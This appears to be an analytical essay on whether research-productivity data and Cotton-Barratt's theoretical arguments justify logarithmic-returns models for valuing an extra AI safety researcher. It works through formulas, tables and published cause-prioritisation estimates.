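# Do research productivity data from mature fields justify logarithmic-returns models of AI safety work?

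## The logarithmic model and the inference that supports it

AI safety research is meant to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm. One branch, alignment research, tries to make those systems pursue what people intend. Other branches look for ways to spot dangerous behaviour before a system goes into use, or to contain the damage if it misbehaves afterwards. The field is small and young compared with the rest of AI research. People who fund it or are thinking of joining it have to decide how much money or time it deserves compared with other work that could prevent disasters or save lives.

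Putting a dollar value on one more AI safety researcher requires estimating both what it is worth to reduce the risk and how much of the risk a researcher removes. The first is easier to estimate. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, by the economist Charles Jones (2025), starts from the figure of about $10 million that US policymakers use for the value of a life. At that rate, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year of US output per head.

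People who compare causes often assume logarithmic returns, meaning that each doubling of research effort reduces risk by about the same amount. This assumption fits a method that the careers adviser 80,000 Hours describes in *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*. The method multiplies three quantities: how much good it would do to solve the whole problem, what share of it a doubling of effort would solve, and how few people or dollars are already devoted to it. 80,000 Hours holds that returns "most likely diminish logarithmically". If that is right, the share solved per doubling stays the same as a field grows, so one estimate of that share applies to a field of any size.

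### Effort stock, marginal value and the formula

Let R be the effort stock, the total research effort relevant to a problem up to a given date, measured here in researcher-years. A field in which 100 people have worked for ten years has an effort stock of 1,000 researcher-years.

The effort stock is a running total, so doubling it takes much more than doubling the number of people at work. A field with a stock of 1,000 researcher-years and 250 current researchers will have a stock of 1,250 after a year. If it hires another 250 people at the start of that year, it will have 1,500, so the extra hiring adds about a quarter of a doubling. 80,000 Hours instead scores a problem by its current annual spending or full-time staff, while others count cumulative effort and weight it by quality.

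The marginal value of research is what the next researcher-year adds. The average value is the total achievement divided by all the researcher-years so far, so it takes only one division to calculate. *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety* (Taylor, 2022) uses an average, dividing the chance that alignment researchers avert a disaster that would otherwise happen by the expected number of people in the field. A reader objected in the comments that the marginal value should be lower, because a field of 500 people should have well over half the chance of success that a field of 1,000 has.

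How far the two figures diverge depends on the shape of returns. Under linear returns every researcher-year adds the same amount, and average and marginal value are equal (if zero effort achieves nothing). Under increasing returns each extra unit of effort achieves more than the one before. Another commenter on Taylor's post imagined such a case, in which one brilliant researcher has almost no chance of making AI safe alone but an entire organisation might. Under diminishing returns each extra unit achieves less, and logarithmic returns are one particular way of diminishing. *Better than logarithmic returns to reasoning* puts the idea in terms of cost: getting an improvement takes a doubling of inputs, and getting the same improvement again takes another doubling. As a formula,

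benefit = k ln R + constant

Here ln is the natural logarithm, k sets how much a doubling is worth, and the constant fixes the starting point. Doubling R adds k ln 2, or about 0.69k, whatever the initial value of R. The marginal value is the slope of the curve, k/R, so when the effort stock is ten times as large, the next researcher-year adds a tenth as much value.

Suppose that a doubling adds 5 percentage points to the chance of success, meaning that catastrophe does not happen. Then k is 0.05 divided by 0.69, or about 0.072. At R = 1,000, the next researcher-year adds 0.072/1,000, which is about 0.007 percentage points, or one chance in 14,000. At R = 10,000, it adds about 0.0007 percentage points.

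Within the doubling from 1,000 to 2,000 researcher-years, each additional researcher-year also adds less than the one before. The first adds 0.007 points, the last adds about half that, and the average is 0.005.

The gap between marginal value and the average over the whole history of the field is wider. If the curve in this example starts from a zero chance of success at 10 researcher-years, the chance at 1,000 is 33 percent, an average of 0.033 percentage points per researcher-year. That is almost five times what the next researcher-year adds. At 10,000 researcher-years, the average is almost seven times the marginal value.

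The logarithmic model can hold only over a limited range of effort. If each doubling of effort adds 5 percentage points to the chance of success, 20 doublings raise it from 0 to 100%, and below some level of effort the formula gives negative probabilities. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who developed the model in a series of essays published by the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, claims only that it holds over a reasonable range and warns that the approximation can break down, "particularly towards the beginning or end of a field".

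A second version of the model is easy to confuse with this one. The commenter who objected to the use of averages proposed that each doubling removes a fixed fraction of the *remaining* risk, and tried values of 5 to 10 percent. That fraction is the relative risk reduction per doubling. If the remaining risk is 20 percent, a relative reduction of 5 percent is one percentage point, a fifth of the benefit in the worked example. The next doubling removes 5 percent of 19 points, which is slightly less. The two versions have nearly the same shape over a few doublings, but a reader who mistakes "5 percent" for "5 points" will greatly overestimate the value of a researcher.

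Diminishing returns need not be logarithmic, either. If benefit grew with the square root of effort, a tenfold rise in R would cut the value of the next researcher-year to about a third, rather than to a tenth as in the logarithmic model. *Pareto-Distributed Opportunities Imply Isoelastic Utility* reports that staff at Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, "tend to think about returns to grantmaking as logarithmic by default". For the charity evaluator GiveWell, though, they have used a flatter curve, on which ten times the spending cuts marginal value by a factor of only about 2.4.

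### The inference from mature fields

The choice of curve therefore matters a great deal, and part of the case for the logarithmic curve comes from fields with long records. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *The law of logarithmic returns*, cites data on drug approvals, quality of life, past research progress and experience curves (which track how the cost of making a product falls as total production grows). Inferring the value of an AI safety researcher from such records takes five steps.

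1. *Research productivity fell in mature fields.* Research productivity is output per unit of research effort, and chip makers, for example, needed more and more researchers for each doubling of chip density. The fall could be partly an artefact, if the statistics miss some of the output or count people whose work had little to do with it.

2. *Output in those fields grew roughly with the logarithm of cumulative effort.* Other curves also flatten as effort grows, and the records may fit one of them as well or better.

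3. *AI safety resembles those fields.* It may be too young, too small or too unsettled for their history to be a guide.

4. *The chance of averting catastrophe therefore rises by a similar amount with each doubling of safety research.* Crop yields rise a little at a time, whereas safety research might make almost no difference to the outcome until the last piece is in place.

5. *An extra researcher is therefore worth k/R.* The R in the formula may be the wrong number, if much past work has stopped being useful or much relevant work went on outside the field.

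It is easy to infer logarithmic returns from falling productivity without noticing the inference. In the online discussion *Constant growth rates in response to exponentially increasing inputs*, a commenter asked how anyone could be sure that the inputs needed for steady progress grow exponentially rather than, say, quadratically. The examples given had shown only that inputs grew faster than returns. If the required inputs grew quadratically, returns would follow a square root, and a tenfold increase in inputs would reduce the value of the next researcher to about a third of its earlier level, rather than the tenth implied by a logarithm.

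The answer also depends on how output is measured. Suppose chip density and cumulative research effort both grow by a constant percentage each year. If each doubling of density counts as one unit of progress, progress is exactly logarithmic in effort. If output is measured in transistors per chip instead, it follows a power of effort, with increasing returns if density grows faster than effort and diminishing returns if it grows more slowly. Applying the logarithmic model to AI safety therefore requires specifying which of these measures corresponds to a percentage point of risk.

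AI safety may not resemble the mature fields that supply the productivity data. People who work on it often describe it as preparadigmatic, meaning that they do not yet agree on its central problems, methods or standards of success. (The word goes back to the philosopher Thomas Kuhn, who used "paradigm" for the shared framework of an established science.) The usual explanation for diminishing returns, which 80,000 Hours also gives, is that people take the best opportunities first, but they can only do this if they can recognise those opportunities. Researchers who still disagree about what the problems are might spend the field's early years on work that leads nowhere, or on work whose main benefit is to make later work possible.

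Some historical evidence supports treating early phases separately. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher proposed a law of logarithmic returns for science in 1978. Wagner-Döbler tested it on 19th-century mathematics and physics in *Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research* (2001). He confirmed the law except in the disciplines' early phases, where a square-root law seemed to fit better.

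Even if all five steps hold, they establish only the shape of the curve. The constant k has to be estimated separately, because the slope of a crop-yield curve is in bushels per acre and can't be converted into percentage points of catastrophe averted. 80,000 Hours says the share solved per doubling is typically the hardest of its three factors to score. When a problem needs new techniques, it says, the scores usually rest on judgement calls, ideally informed by a survey of experts. An estimate of the form k/R can therefore have no data behind k, even when decades of data support the shape of the curve.

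### A summary of data or an expression of ignorance

So far, this section has treated the logarithmic model as a claim that equal gains followed each doubling of research effort in many fields. Some people instead use the model to represent their uncertainty about how hard a problem is, when they don't know its difficulty even to the nearest factor of ten.

Cotton-Barratt starts with a problem that research solves once effort reaches some threshold, with no benefit before then. Someone who has no idea where the threshold lies might think it equally likely to fall within any doubling of effort across a wide range. Each doubling in that range then raises the chance of success by the same amount.

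The logarithmic model does not require progress to be gradual. Suppose the threshold for success turns out to be 30,000 researcher-years. The graph of results would be flat up to that point and then jump to complete success, so a logarithmic curve would fit it poorly. But a funder who knew nothing about the threshold would not have been wrong to choose the logarithmic curve in advance.

The two uses of the model therefore need different support. If the model is used to summarize data, the records must be sound and AI safety must be enough like the fields that produced them. One well-measured field with a different curve counts against the model, and so does any important difference between the problems in the measured fields and the problem of making AI safe. This use requires all five steps of the inference to hold.

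When the model is used to express ignorance, it doesn't depend on the first three steps. It only has to describe accurately what the person using it knows. Falling research productivity in semiconductors does little to support or undermine it, but knowledge of the problem itself does undermine it. For example, someone who learns that any solution would take at least 5,000 researcher-years should stop giving the doublings below 5,000 the same probability as the rest.

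The meaning of the multiplier k also depends on whether the logarithmic model summarizes data or expresses ignorance. If it summarizes data, k is a measured slope, though no one can measure it for AI safety. If it expresses ignorance, k depends on how wide a range of difficulties a person considers plausible. A wider range puts less probability on any one doubling, which makes the next researcher less valuable.

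Advocates of the model often offer theoretical and empirical support together, as 80,000 Hours does in a single sentence. Cotton-Barratt tries to connect the two, arguing that a field made up of many separate problems, with difficulties spread over several orders of magnitude, should show roughly logarithmic returns in hindsight as well as in expectation. That argument depends on assumptions about how hard the problems are, how much each is worth and in what order people tackle them.

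## Theoretical arguments for logarithmic returns

Cotton-Barratt offers two arguments for logarithmic returns, neither of which relies on records of past research. The first concerns a single problem of unknown difficulty, and the second concerns a field of many problems, some far harder than others.

### A single problem of unknown difficulty

Cotton-Barratt makes the single-problem argument in *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, an essay for the Global Priorities Project. It concerns problems that people have to solve only once and can't easily compare with others, such as building an economical fusion reactor or writing down a concrete description of human values. Proofreading a book is different, because someone can time a few pages and estimate the rest. Splitting a research question into smaller ones doesn't allow a similar estimate, since one of them may hold nearly all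 the difficulty.

Such a problem has a threshold difficulty, D, which is the amount of research effort needed to solve it. Researchers differ in skill, and some get lucky, but Cotton-Barratt expects that accounting for this would change the results very little.

Cotton-Barratt's rule of thumb is that the model applies when people know so little about the difficulty D that, for any amount X, they give at most a 30 percent chance that D lies between X and 10X. On a logarithmic scale, where every tenfold increase takes up the same width, such beliefs form a broad, smooth curve, probably with a single peak. Any short stretch of that curve is nearly flat. A curve that is exactly flat on this scale is a log-uniform distribution, which gives equal probability to every doubling within a range. The range must be finite because the probabilities must add up to 100 percent, so he replaces the curve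 with a log-uniform distribution between a lowest plausible difficulty x and a highest plausible difficulty y.

Suppose someone's beliefs about how much effort success requires form a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, centred on 10,000 researcher-years and just wide enough to satisfy the 30 percent rule. Doubling effort adds about 9 percentage points to the chance of success around 10,000 researcher-years, a little under 6 around 500 or 200,000, and only about 1 around 25 or 4 million. The logarithmic model is therefore a decent guide within a factor of twenty of this person's best guess, but a bad one much further out.

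The formulas follow directly from the box. If researchers put in a total effort of z, they succeed if D is no greater than z, and the chance of that is the share of the box that lies below z:

chance of success by z = ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

Let w stand for ln(y/x), the width of the box. The slope of the curve is the chance that the next unit of effort solves the problem:

chance of success from the next unit = 1/(zw)

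This is the k/R of the logarithmic model, with z as the effort stock and k equal to 1/w.

If a problem might need anything from 100 to 1 million researcher-years, the range spans four factors of ten, each with a 25 percent chance of containing the amount required. The width of the range in natural-log units, w, is ln 10,000, or about 9.2. Each doubling of effort within the range adds about 7.5 percentage points to the chance of a solution. After 1,000 researcher-years, the next one has about a 1 in 9,200 chance of solving the problem.

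That is the chance as someone would have seen it before any work began. If researchers have already put in z without success, and would have recognised success had it come, then D must be greater than z. The part of the box below z drops out, and the rest scales up to fill the missing probability:

chance of success from the next unit, after z has failed = 1/(z(ln y − ln z))

| Researcher-years so far | Chance, before work began, of success by this point | Next researcher-year, as seen before work began | Next researcher-year, after failure so far |
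|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 25% | 1 in 9,200 | 1 in 6,900 |
| 10,000 | 50% | 1 in 92,000 | 1 in 46,000 |
| 100,000 | 75% | 1 in 920,000 | 1 in 230,000 |

If work so far has failed, the value of the next researcher-year falls more slowly than k/R with a fixed k. A hundredfold rise in effort cuts it by a factor of 33. Beyond about 370,000 researcher-years it would rise, because someone certain that D is below 1 million must expect success soon as effort approaches that figure. This is an artefact of assuming a sharp upper limit on D. Looking ahead from any one point, returns are still logarithmic. For example, after 1,000 researcher-years without success, each further doubling up to 1 million adds about 10 percentage points to the chance of success.

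Some people may be too ignorant to name an x and a y at all. For them Cotton-Barratt considers a distribution with no built-in scale, which has to follow a power law. Ruling out every difficulty below the effort already spent turns it into a Pareto distribution, in which the chance that D exceeds z shrinks as a fixed power of z. (Fallenstein and Mennen had proposed the same distribution for the difficulty of building a general-purpose AI.) If α is that power, then

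chance of success from the next unit, after z has failed = α/z

Both the box and the Pareto distribution give a chance that depends on 1/z, but with the Pareto distribution the multiplier stays the same however long the failure continues. Each doubling of effort then removes the same fraction of the remaining chance of failure, about 10 percent when α is 0.15. This is the version of the logarithmic model that uses a relative risk reduction per doubling. The box instead adds the same number of percentage points to the chance of success per doubling, measured from a fixed starting point. Choosing between the two versions means deciding whether there is a highest plausible difficulty.

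Cotton-Barratt sees no way to work out α from first principles, though a broad survey of solved problems might provide an estimate. He thinks most people would find the width of a box easier to judge than α. When a reader asked whether any set of solved problems had in fact followed a Pareto distribution, he answered that he hadn't really been defending it. The Pareto distribution also gives the next minute of work a real chance of success, even though people can often see that a solution isn't that close; for example, nobody thinks another $100 will produce a fusion reactor today.

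Both distributions leave out the possibility that no amount of effort would be enough. Another reader raised this by asking Cotton-Barratt how long he expected to practise a spell from Harry Potter before it worked. Cotton-Barratt replied that the chance of success should be multiplied by the probability that the task is possible. That probability ought to fall as effort fails. Someone who starts out 80 percent sure that a problem is solvable, and holds the beliefs in the example above, should be 75 percent sure after 1,000 researcher-years without success and only 50 percent sure after 100,000. Failure therefore raises the chance that the next unit of effort will solve the problem if a solution exists, but lowers the chance that one does.

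### What happens when people know more

The single-problem argument assumes we know very little about how hard the problem is, and even fairly modest knowledge can undermine it. Cotton-Barratt describes a project that combines a task of unknown difficulty with a routine part that will take 1,000 units of effort. The project can't succeed with less than 1,000 units, and many of the plausible totals are just above that. If the unknown part is equally likely to fall in any doubling between 1 and 1 million units, then increasing total effort from 1,000 to 2,000 units raises the chance of success from zero to 50 percent. The next doubling adds only 8 percentage points. Returns become roughly logarithmic only at higher levels of effort.

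A known upper limit on the effort required instead causes a sudden jump in the chance of success. Suppose a slow, repetitive method is sure to work with 100,000 units of effort, and the open question is whether a quicker one exists. With the box from 100 to 1 million, each doubling of effort adds the usual 7.5 points until effort reaches 100,000, when the remaining 25 points are added at once.

One counterexample from online discussion of the model is the COVID-19 vaccine. When the disease emerged, nobody had spent any money on finding and distributing a vaccine against it. Doubling spending from $1 million to $2 million could not have paid for getting doses to billions of people, but doubling it from $100 billion to $200 billion could have made a real difference. Early spending is sometimes valuable because it attracts more money later, which can restore roughly logarithmic returns in expectation.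 For COVID-19, though, far more than $2 million was obviously coming whatever the early spenders did.

Cotton-Barratt himself says that logarithmic returns are not always the right model, especially where people understand the available interventions well and care mainly about their direct effects.

AI safety researchers know a few things of this kind. For instance, any method has to be implemented and tested on the systems it is meant for, which takes a minimum amount of work. But a minimum of a few hundred researcher-years hardly matters if most of the plausible difficulties are in the tens of thousands. At the upper end, nobody has a slow but sure way to make very capable AI systems safe, other than not building them. In this respect, AI safety is more like fusion, as Cotton-Barratt described it, than like vaccine distribution.

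### Deadlines and other people's work

The formulas give the chance that the next unit of effort solves the problem. A funder needs a slightly different figure, namely how much an extra contribution changes the chance of a solution in time, given what others will do anyway.

*Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* (finm, 2024) applies the log-uniform model to problems where nearly all the benefit comes from complete success. Its intended examples include open questions in AI alignment. Suppose the rest of the world will put in 10,000 researcher-years before a solution is needed, and a group could add 3,000. If the group's best guess is that the problem needs 12,000, its work looks decisive. But if the group believes the difficulty could be anywhere from 100 to 1 million researcher-years, the chance that its work is decisive is ln(13,000/10,000) divided by ln 10,000, or 2.8 percent.

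Replying to the post, Cotton-Barratt pointed out that a single best guess can also make work look worse than it is. If the group guessed 50,000 researcher-years, it would conclude that its 3,000 were useless, even though the chance would still be 2.8 percent.

He also observed that extra work on an all-or-nothing problem often brings the solution forward rather than determining whether the problem is ever solved. The main exceptions are problems with a deadline. AI safety looks like one of these, at least in part, because a method found after a catastrophe can't prevent it. In finm's model, solving a problem means solving it by some date.

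When a problem has a deadline, the formula should use the total effort expected by then rather than the effort so far. Suppose a field has put in 1,000 researcher-years without success and will reach 10,000 by the deadline. One more researcher-year today raises the final total from 10,000 to 10,001. With the same box as before, that increases the chance of success by about 1 in 69,000. Using today's total of 1,000 would give 1 in 6,900, which is ten times too high.

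The error is smaller if the deadline might come soon, because the final total might then not be much larger than today's. Early work can also be worth more than this calculation allows if it draws in researchers who would otherwise have done something else. Still, anyone who thinks the deadline is years away and divides k by the present size of a fast-growing field is overvaluing the next researcher.

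### A field of many problems

Cotton-Barratt's "law of logarithmic returns" is the claim that a field's results will look roughly logarithmic even in hindsight. He assumes that the difficulties of problems are spread fairly smoothly over several factors of ten, that hard problems are worth the same on average as easy ones, and that no single discovery is worth far more than the next best.

Suppose researchers always take the easiest remaining problem in a field that has ten problems of difficulty 1, ten of difficulty 10, ten of difficulty 100 and ten of difficulty 1,000, all equally valuable. The easiest ten take 10 units of effort in total, the next ten take 100, then 1,000, then 10,000. Each batch brings the same benefit but takes ten times as much effort as the one before, so every tenfold increase in effort produces about the same amount of progress.

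Researchers who also knew the benefits would start with the problems that offer the most benefit per unit of effort. The result is much the same if difficulties vary by a factor of thousands and benefits vary much less, because that ranking is then mostly a ranking by difficulty.

Researchers who knew nothing about either might put equal effort into every problem at once. They would still solve the easiest problems first, but much of their effort would go into problems they won't finish for a long time. Cotton-Barratt modeled this in a spreadsheet with 100 equally valuable problems. The easiest has difficulty 1 and each problem after it is 5 percent harder than the one before, so the hardest has a difficulty of about 125. Solving them all takes about 2,600 units of effort. (His total of 2,484 leaves out the hardest problem.) The table compares his results for parallel work with what the same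 field would produce if researchers took the easiest problem first.

| Effort so far | Solved, easiest first | Cost of the next problem | Solved, all in parallel | Cost of the next problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 49 | 11 | 16 | 9 |
| 1,000 | 80 | 50 | 58 | 34 |
| 2,000 | 94 | 98 | 81 | 47 |

Under exactly logarithmic returns, the effort needed to solve the next problem would rise fivefold as total effort grew from 200 to 1,000 units, then double by 2,000 units. Solving the easiest problems first comes close, with factors of 4.5 and 2. Parallel work gives factors of 3.9 and 1.4, so its returns diminish more slowly. The gap shrinks when the field is larger. With 200 problems instead of 100, Cotton-Barratt found a factor of 1.9 for parallel work between 1,000 and 2,000 units.

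He doubts that the gap matters much in practice. It arises because researchers who have solved most of their problems can concentrate on the few that remain, but in real fields the list of open questions usually grows as people work. He suggests that the classification of finite simple groups, a huge but bounded project in mathematics, may be an exception. Real researchers partly know which problems are easy or valuable, so he expects real fields to fall somewhere between parallel work and the ideal order.

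The spreadsheet field also shows why Cotton-Barratt warns against using the law near the beginning or end of a field. Even when researchers take the easiest problem first, they solve only six problems in the doubling from 10 to 20 units, compared with 14 in the doubling from 1,000 to 2,000. At the start, the problems are all about equally easy, so returns are closer to linear than logarithmic. At the end, there is nothing left to solve. Using the law with confidence requires knowing that the field is in its middle stretch, which is hard to establish for a young field.

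### How well AI safety fits

AI safety contains many problems that different people can work on separately, such as detecting deception, understanding what happens inside a model, and limiting the harm a misbehaving system could do. Some of the solutions, like a better test for dangerous behaviour, are useful alone. But the field argument relies on adding up the benefits of separate solutions, and the sum means little if preventing catastrophe requires several of them at once.

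It would also fail if one discovery mattered much more than the rest. A reliable way to give AI systems the goals their designers intend might be such a discovery, since many other safety measures exist to cope with its absence. Cotton-Barratt advises returning to the single-problem model in such cases, or trying a mixture of the two models. Returns might then be logarithmic in expectation, but actual progress would consist of small gains and one large jump, and it would be hard to predict the timing of the jump from the progress before it.

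Of the model's assumptions, AI safety seems least likely to meet the one that difficulty is unrelated to benefit. Methods that work on today's systems are probably easier to find than methods that would work on systems far more capable than people, and the harder methods would prevent more harm. Suppose that in the field of 40 problems, each tenfold increase in difficulty came with about a threefold increase in benefit. The four batches would then be worth 10, 32, 100 and 316, instead of 10 each, and returns would follow a square-root curve, not a logarithmic one.

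In some fields, the simplest breakthroughs instead bring the largest benefits, so returns diminish faster than logarithmically. In AI safety, these breakthroughs may be basic precautions that prevent careless accidents. Nobody has a list of AI safety problems with their difficulties and benefits, so whether returns diminish faster or slower than logarithmically is a matter of judgement.

Researchers also have to recognise success. In mathematics they usually can, because others can check a proof. A safety method might pass every available test and still fail on a more capable system, or on one that can tell when it is being tested. If researchers couldn't recognise a solution, they couldn't infer that the problem needs more effort than they have already spent, and the higher estimates for work after failure would no longer apply. In the earlier example, the chance at 1,000 researcher-years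 would go back from one in 6,900 to one in 9,200, which is a small correction. The bigger problem is that developers may never adopt a solution that nobody recognises, or may trust a false one instead.

A solution might also be partial, lowering the risk without removing it. Even unlimited technical research might leave the dangers of people misusing a system or ignoring available safety methods. The single-problem model can still describe the part of the risk that research can remove, if the value placed on success covers only that part.

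Without data, the field argument gives little support to a logarithmic model of AI safety work, because it depends on facts about the field's problems that nobody has established. The single-problem argument holds up better, and it also limits k. A box that satisfies the 30 percent rule has to span at least 3.3 factors of ten, so someone whose present beliefs fit that rule can expect a doubling of effort to add at most about 9 percentage points to the chance of solving the problem, assuming that a solution exists. If the box spans eight factors of ten, the figure is still nearly 4 points. Converting these figures into reductions in risk requires multiplying them by the probability that a solution exists, and by the probability that catastrophe would follow without it but not with it.

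## How cause prioritizers valued an extra safety researcher

Several people have estimated how much one more safety researcher reduces the risk of catastrophe, but none of them had a measurement of how much safety research has reduced it so far. They estimated the effect of extra research from their own judgement, from theoretical arguments like Cotton-Barratt's or, in one case, from a comment under somebody else's estimate.

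### Dividing up the effect of a doubling

80,000 Hours scores causes on scale, solvability and neglectedness, which other writers call importance, tractability and neglectedness (ITN). Two extra points on any factor mean a tenfold difference in that factor, so adding the scores is equivalent to multiplying the factors.

A problem scores 16 for scale if solving it would reduce the risk of extinction by 10 percentage points, 6 for solvability if doubling the effort would solve 10 percent of it, and 6 for neglectedness if 1,000 people work on it full-time. In the framework's conversion table, the total of 28 means that each extra person reduces existential risk (the risk of extinction or a similarly permanent disaster) by 0.001 percentage points. Doubling the field would add 1,000 people and remove 10 percent of a 10-point risk, or one percentage point, so each person accounts for a thousandth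 of a point.

80,000 Hours calls these figures extremely approximate and prefers to use the scores to compare problems. Even in those comparisons, it treats a gap of 3 points, a factor of about 30, as close. It also counts only people who work on a problem directly, and accounts for everyone else's contribution by lowering the solvability score.

Solvability was a qualitative score until 80,000 Hours (2017) redefined it as the share of a problem that doubling the resources would solve. finm points out that the framework's three factors multiply by definition to give the value of extra work, whatever the shape of returns. Someone can therefore score AI safety once, at its present size, with little need for the logarithmic model, but needs it to keep the same solvability score after the field has grown tenfold.

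The Global Priorities Project made a similar calculation for AI safety alone. *How much does work in AI safety help the world?* (2015) introduced its online tool, which used a method of Cotton-Barratt's to estimate the chance that one person who joins the field will avert an existential catastrophe. Users supplied three numbers:

- the total existential risk from highly capable AI, allowing for all the safety work that people will do
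- the share of the bad outcomes that doubling the research community would avert
- the size of that community by the time such systems exist

The simplest method is to multiply the risk by the share and divide by the number of people. With a risk of 10 percent, a share of 10 percent and 10,000 people, that gives one chance in a million.

The tool asked for the eventual size of the field, so its users didn't mistakenly divide by today's effort when the deadline was years away. One reader objected that each early researcher should count for more, since even many people joining late can't make up for lost time. One of the tool's creators guessed that this would change the answer by less than a factor of ten.

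All three inputs were the user's own guesses, and another reader complained that they were now confused about two quantities instead of one. The announcement claimed only that the answer should be within a few orders of magnitude of the truth, but it offered a lenient benchmark. Fewer than 10 billion people share influence over the future, so a career with much less than a 1 in 10 billion chance of averting catastrophe is probably a poor use of one person's share. An estimate of one in a million is 10,000 times higher than that, so it would still exceed the benchmark after being corrected for a thousandfold overestimate.

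The Global Priorities Project also proposed a fuller model of marginal cost-effectiveness in AI safety that included diminishing returns and uncertainty about when human-level AI would arrive. Its abstract describes estimating the parameters as a major part of the work.

### How much a doubling could plausibly solve

Thomas Kwa (2022), in *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, tried to bound the effect of doubling resources without data on any particular problem. Kwa's baseline is a problem that a doubling has a 10 percent chance of solving. If a problem were ten times less tractable, each doubling would add only one percentage point, so reaching 10 percent would take ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources. Kwa thinks humanity could do much better than that on most solvable problems, such as building a Mars colony or proving the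 Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that was still open in 2022. If a problem were ten times more tractable than the baseline, a single doubling would solve it completely, and people rarely find important problems that tractable still unsolved. So for most problems, a doubling should solve between 1 and 100 percent of the problem.

This still leaves a wide range for AI safety. If the risk is 10 percent and 1,000 people work in the field, one more person would reduce the risk by between one in a million and one in 10,000.

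The lower bound also relies on logarithmic returns, since it spreads a 10 percent chance evenly over ten doublings. When a reader asked whether this assumed the conclusion, Kwa replied that it assumed something that implies the conclusion. To support this assumption, the post cites Cotton-Barratt and the pattern that mathematicians prove a roughly constant percentage of conjectures each year, while the number of mathematicians has grown roughly exponentially.

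If the percentage refers to conjectures that are still open, the pattern fits a different curve from logarithmic returns. For example, if mathematicians prove 2 percent of the open conjectures each year and total effort doubles every 20 years, each doubling removes about a third of the remaining conjectures, so the number of proofs per doubling shrinks. Logarithmic returns would require a constant number of proofs each year. The two curves look alike only while most of the conjectures are still open.

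Kwa lists several exceptions to the hundredfold range. A problem may be impossible, its returns may be far from logarithmic, or nobody may have a plan for solving it, as with teleportation. Some people in the field think AI alignment is in the last group. One reader cited a summary of views at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety organisations, according to which its staff "don't see a promising angle of attack on the core problem". Anyone who agrees has no reason to accept the 1 percent minimum.

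Another reader doubted that the argument works for fields with almost no resources, a stage AI safety has passed. The reader argued that people may have avoided such fields because it is hard to make progress in them. This reader had looked into adaptation to extreme heat as a cause for donors and couldn't find a single organisation to fund.

### A fixed fraction of the remaining risk

In a 2022 estimate, Taylor gave the whole field a 10 percent chance of averting disaster in the scenarios where its work mattered. The commenter who objected to Taylor's use of an average instead assumed, for the sake of argument, a relative risk reduction of 5 to 10 percent per doubling, but gave no evidence for that range. Under that assumption, the commenter wrote, the results could be similar to Taylor's but a bit smaller.

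A constant relative reduction per doubling is not strictly logarithmic. If r is the relative reduction, each doubling multiplies the remaining risk by 1 − r, which makes the risk a power law in the effort stock R:

risk = c × R^(−γ), with γ = −log2(1 − r)

The constant c sets the starting level. The formula for γ follows because doubling R multiplies R^(−γ) by 2^(−γ), which has to equal 1 − r. When r is 10 percent, γ is 0.152, and when r is 5 percent, γ is 0.074. (This is the same as the power α in Cotton-Barratt's Pareto distribution.) The slope of the curve gives the value of more work:

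risk removed by the next researcher-year = γ × risk / R

Suppose the remaining risk is 10 percent and the effort stock is 10,000 researcher-years. If r is 10 percent, one more researcher-year lowers the risk by 0.152 × 0.1 / 10,000, or about 1.5 in a million. If r is 5 percent, it lowers the risk by about half as much, 0.74 in a million.

A strictly logarithmic curve that starts from the same point and also removes one percentage point in the first doubling gives almost the same answer, 1.4 in a million. The curves separate as effort grows. After five doublings, the power law leaves a risk of 5.9 percent and the logarithmic curve 5 percent. After ten, the power law leaves 3.5 percent and the logarithmic curve reaches zero, so any further effort would make its risk negative. The power law never produces a negative risk, but its marginal value falls faster. When R rises tenfold, the value of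 the next researcher-year falls by a factor of 14, compared with 10 under logarithmic returns.

80,000 Hours uses both versions. It defines solvability in one place as the fraction of the problem that a doubling would solve, which gives the logarithmic curve, and in another as the fraction of the *remaining* problem, which gives the power law.

Hazem (2026), in *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?*, made the commenter's 5 percent the default in a calculator. Hazem, a first-year university student choosing a career, wanted a deliberately sceptical estimate of what a new graduate could contribute. The main inputs were:

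| Input | Default |
|---|---|
| Chance of AI catastrophe | 0.75% |
| Relative risk reduction per doubling | 5% |
| Total effort of the field | about 15,000 researcher-years |
| Graduate's contribution over 3.6 working years, adjusted for inexperience | 1.7 researcher-years |
| Share of that work nobody else would have done | 30% |
| Present and future people at stake | about 90 billion |
| Cost of saving a life through the charities GiveWell recommends | $4,000 |

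According to the calculator, the career would do as much good as donating $13.6 million to those charities. With the same inputs, the power-law formula gives a risk reduction of about 1 in 53 million, equivalent to roughly 1,700 lives or $6.8 million. That is half the published figure, so the calculator probably differs somewhere from the post's description of it.

Hazem writes of the 5 percent, "Nobody has measured it empirically." Some other inputs are based on data. For example, the discount for a beginner's work is based on a finding that the less productive half of researchers at Norwegian universities produced 15 percent of the output.

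Hazem mistakenly attributed the 0.75 percent chance of catastrophe to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters. In May 2026 one of its members pointed out that the group's published estimate was 25 percent. Using that figure would multiply the value of the career by 33. Hazem now endorses the post only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply.

### Averages in place of marginal values

*Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* (2026) starts from the effect of the whole field, as Taylor did. In its middle case, 2,500 researchers work for five years and have a 50 percent chance of reducing the risk of extinction by 5 percentage points. The expected reduction is 2.5 points, or 2 in a million for each of the 12,500 researcher-years. In the low case, 10,000 researchers work for 20 years for a 1 percent chance of a one-point reduction, which comes to one in 2 billion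 per researcher-year. The middle case works out at one life saved for every five minutes of work, and the low case at one for every year.

These are averages, and the marginal value could be much lower. Suppose the benefit in the middle case grows logarithmically, from nothing at 100 researcher-years to 2.5 percentage points at 12,500. The next researcher-year then lowers the risk by about 0.4 in a million, a fifth of the average.

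80,000 Hours divides the effect of a doubling by the number of people it takes. This also gives an average, but over future work, so it understates the value of the next researcher-year. The error is smaller than the overstatement from averaging over past work. In the example with a 10 percent risk, 10,000 researcher-years and a 10 percent relative reduction, the average over the next doubling is 1 in a million, compared with 1.5 in a million for the next researcher-year.

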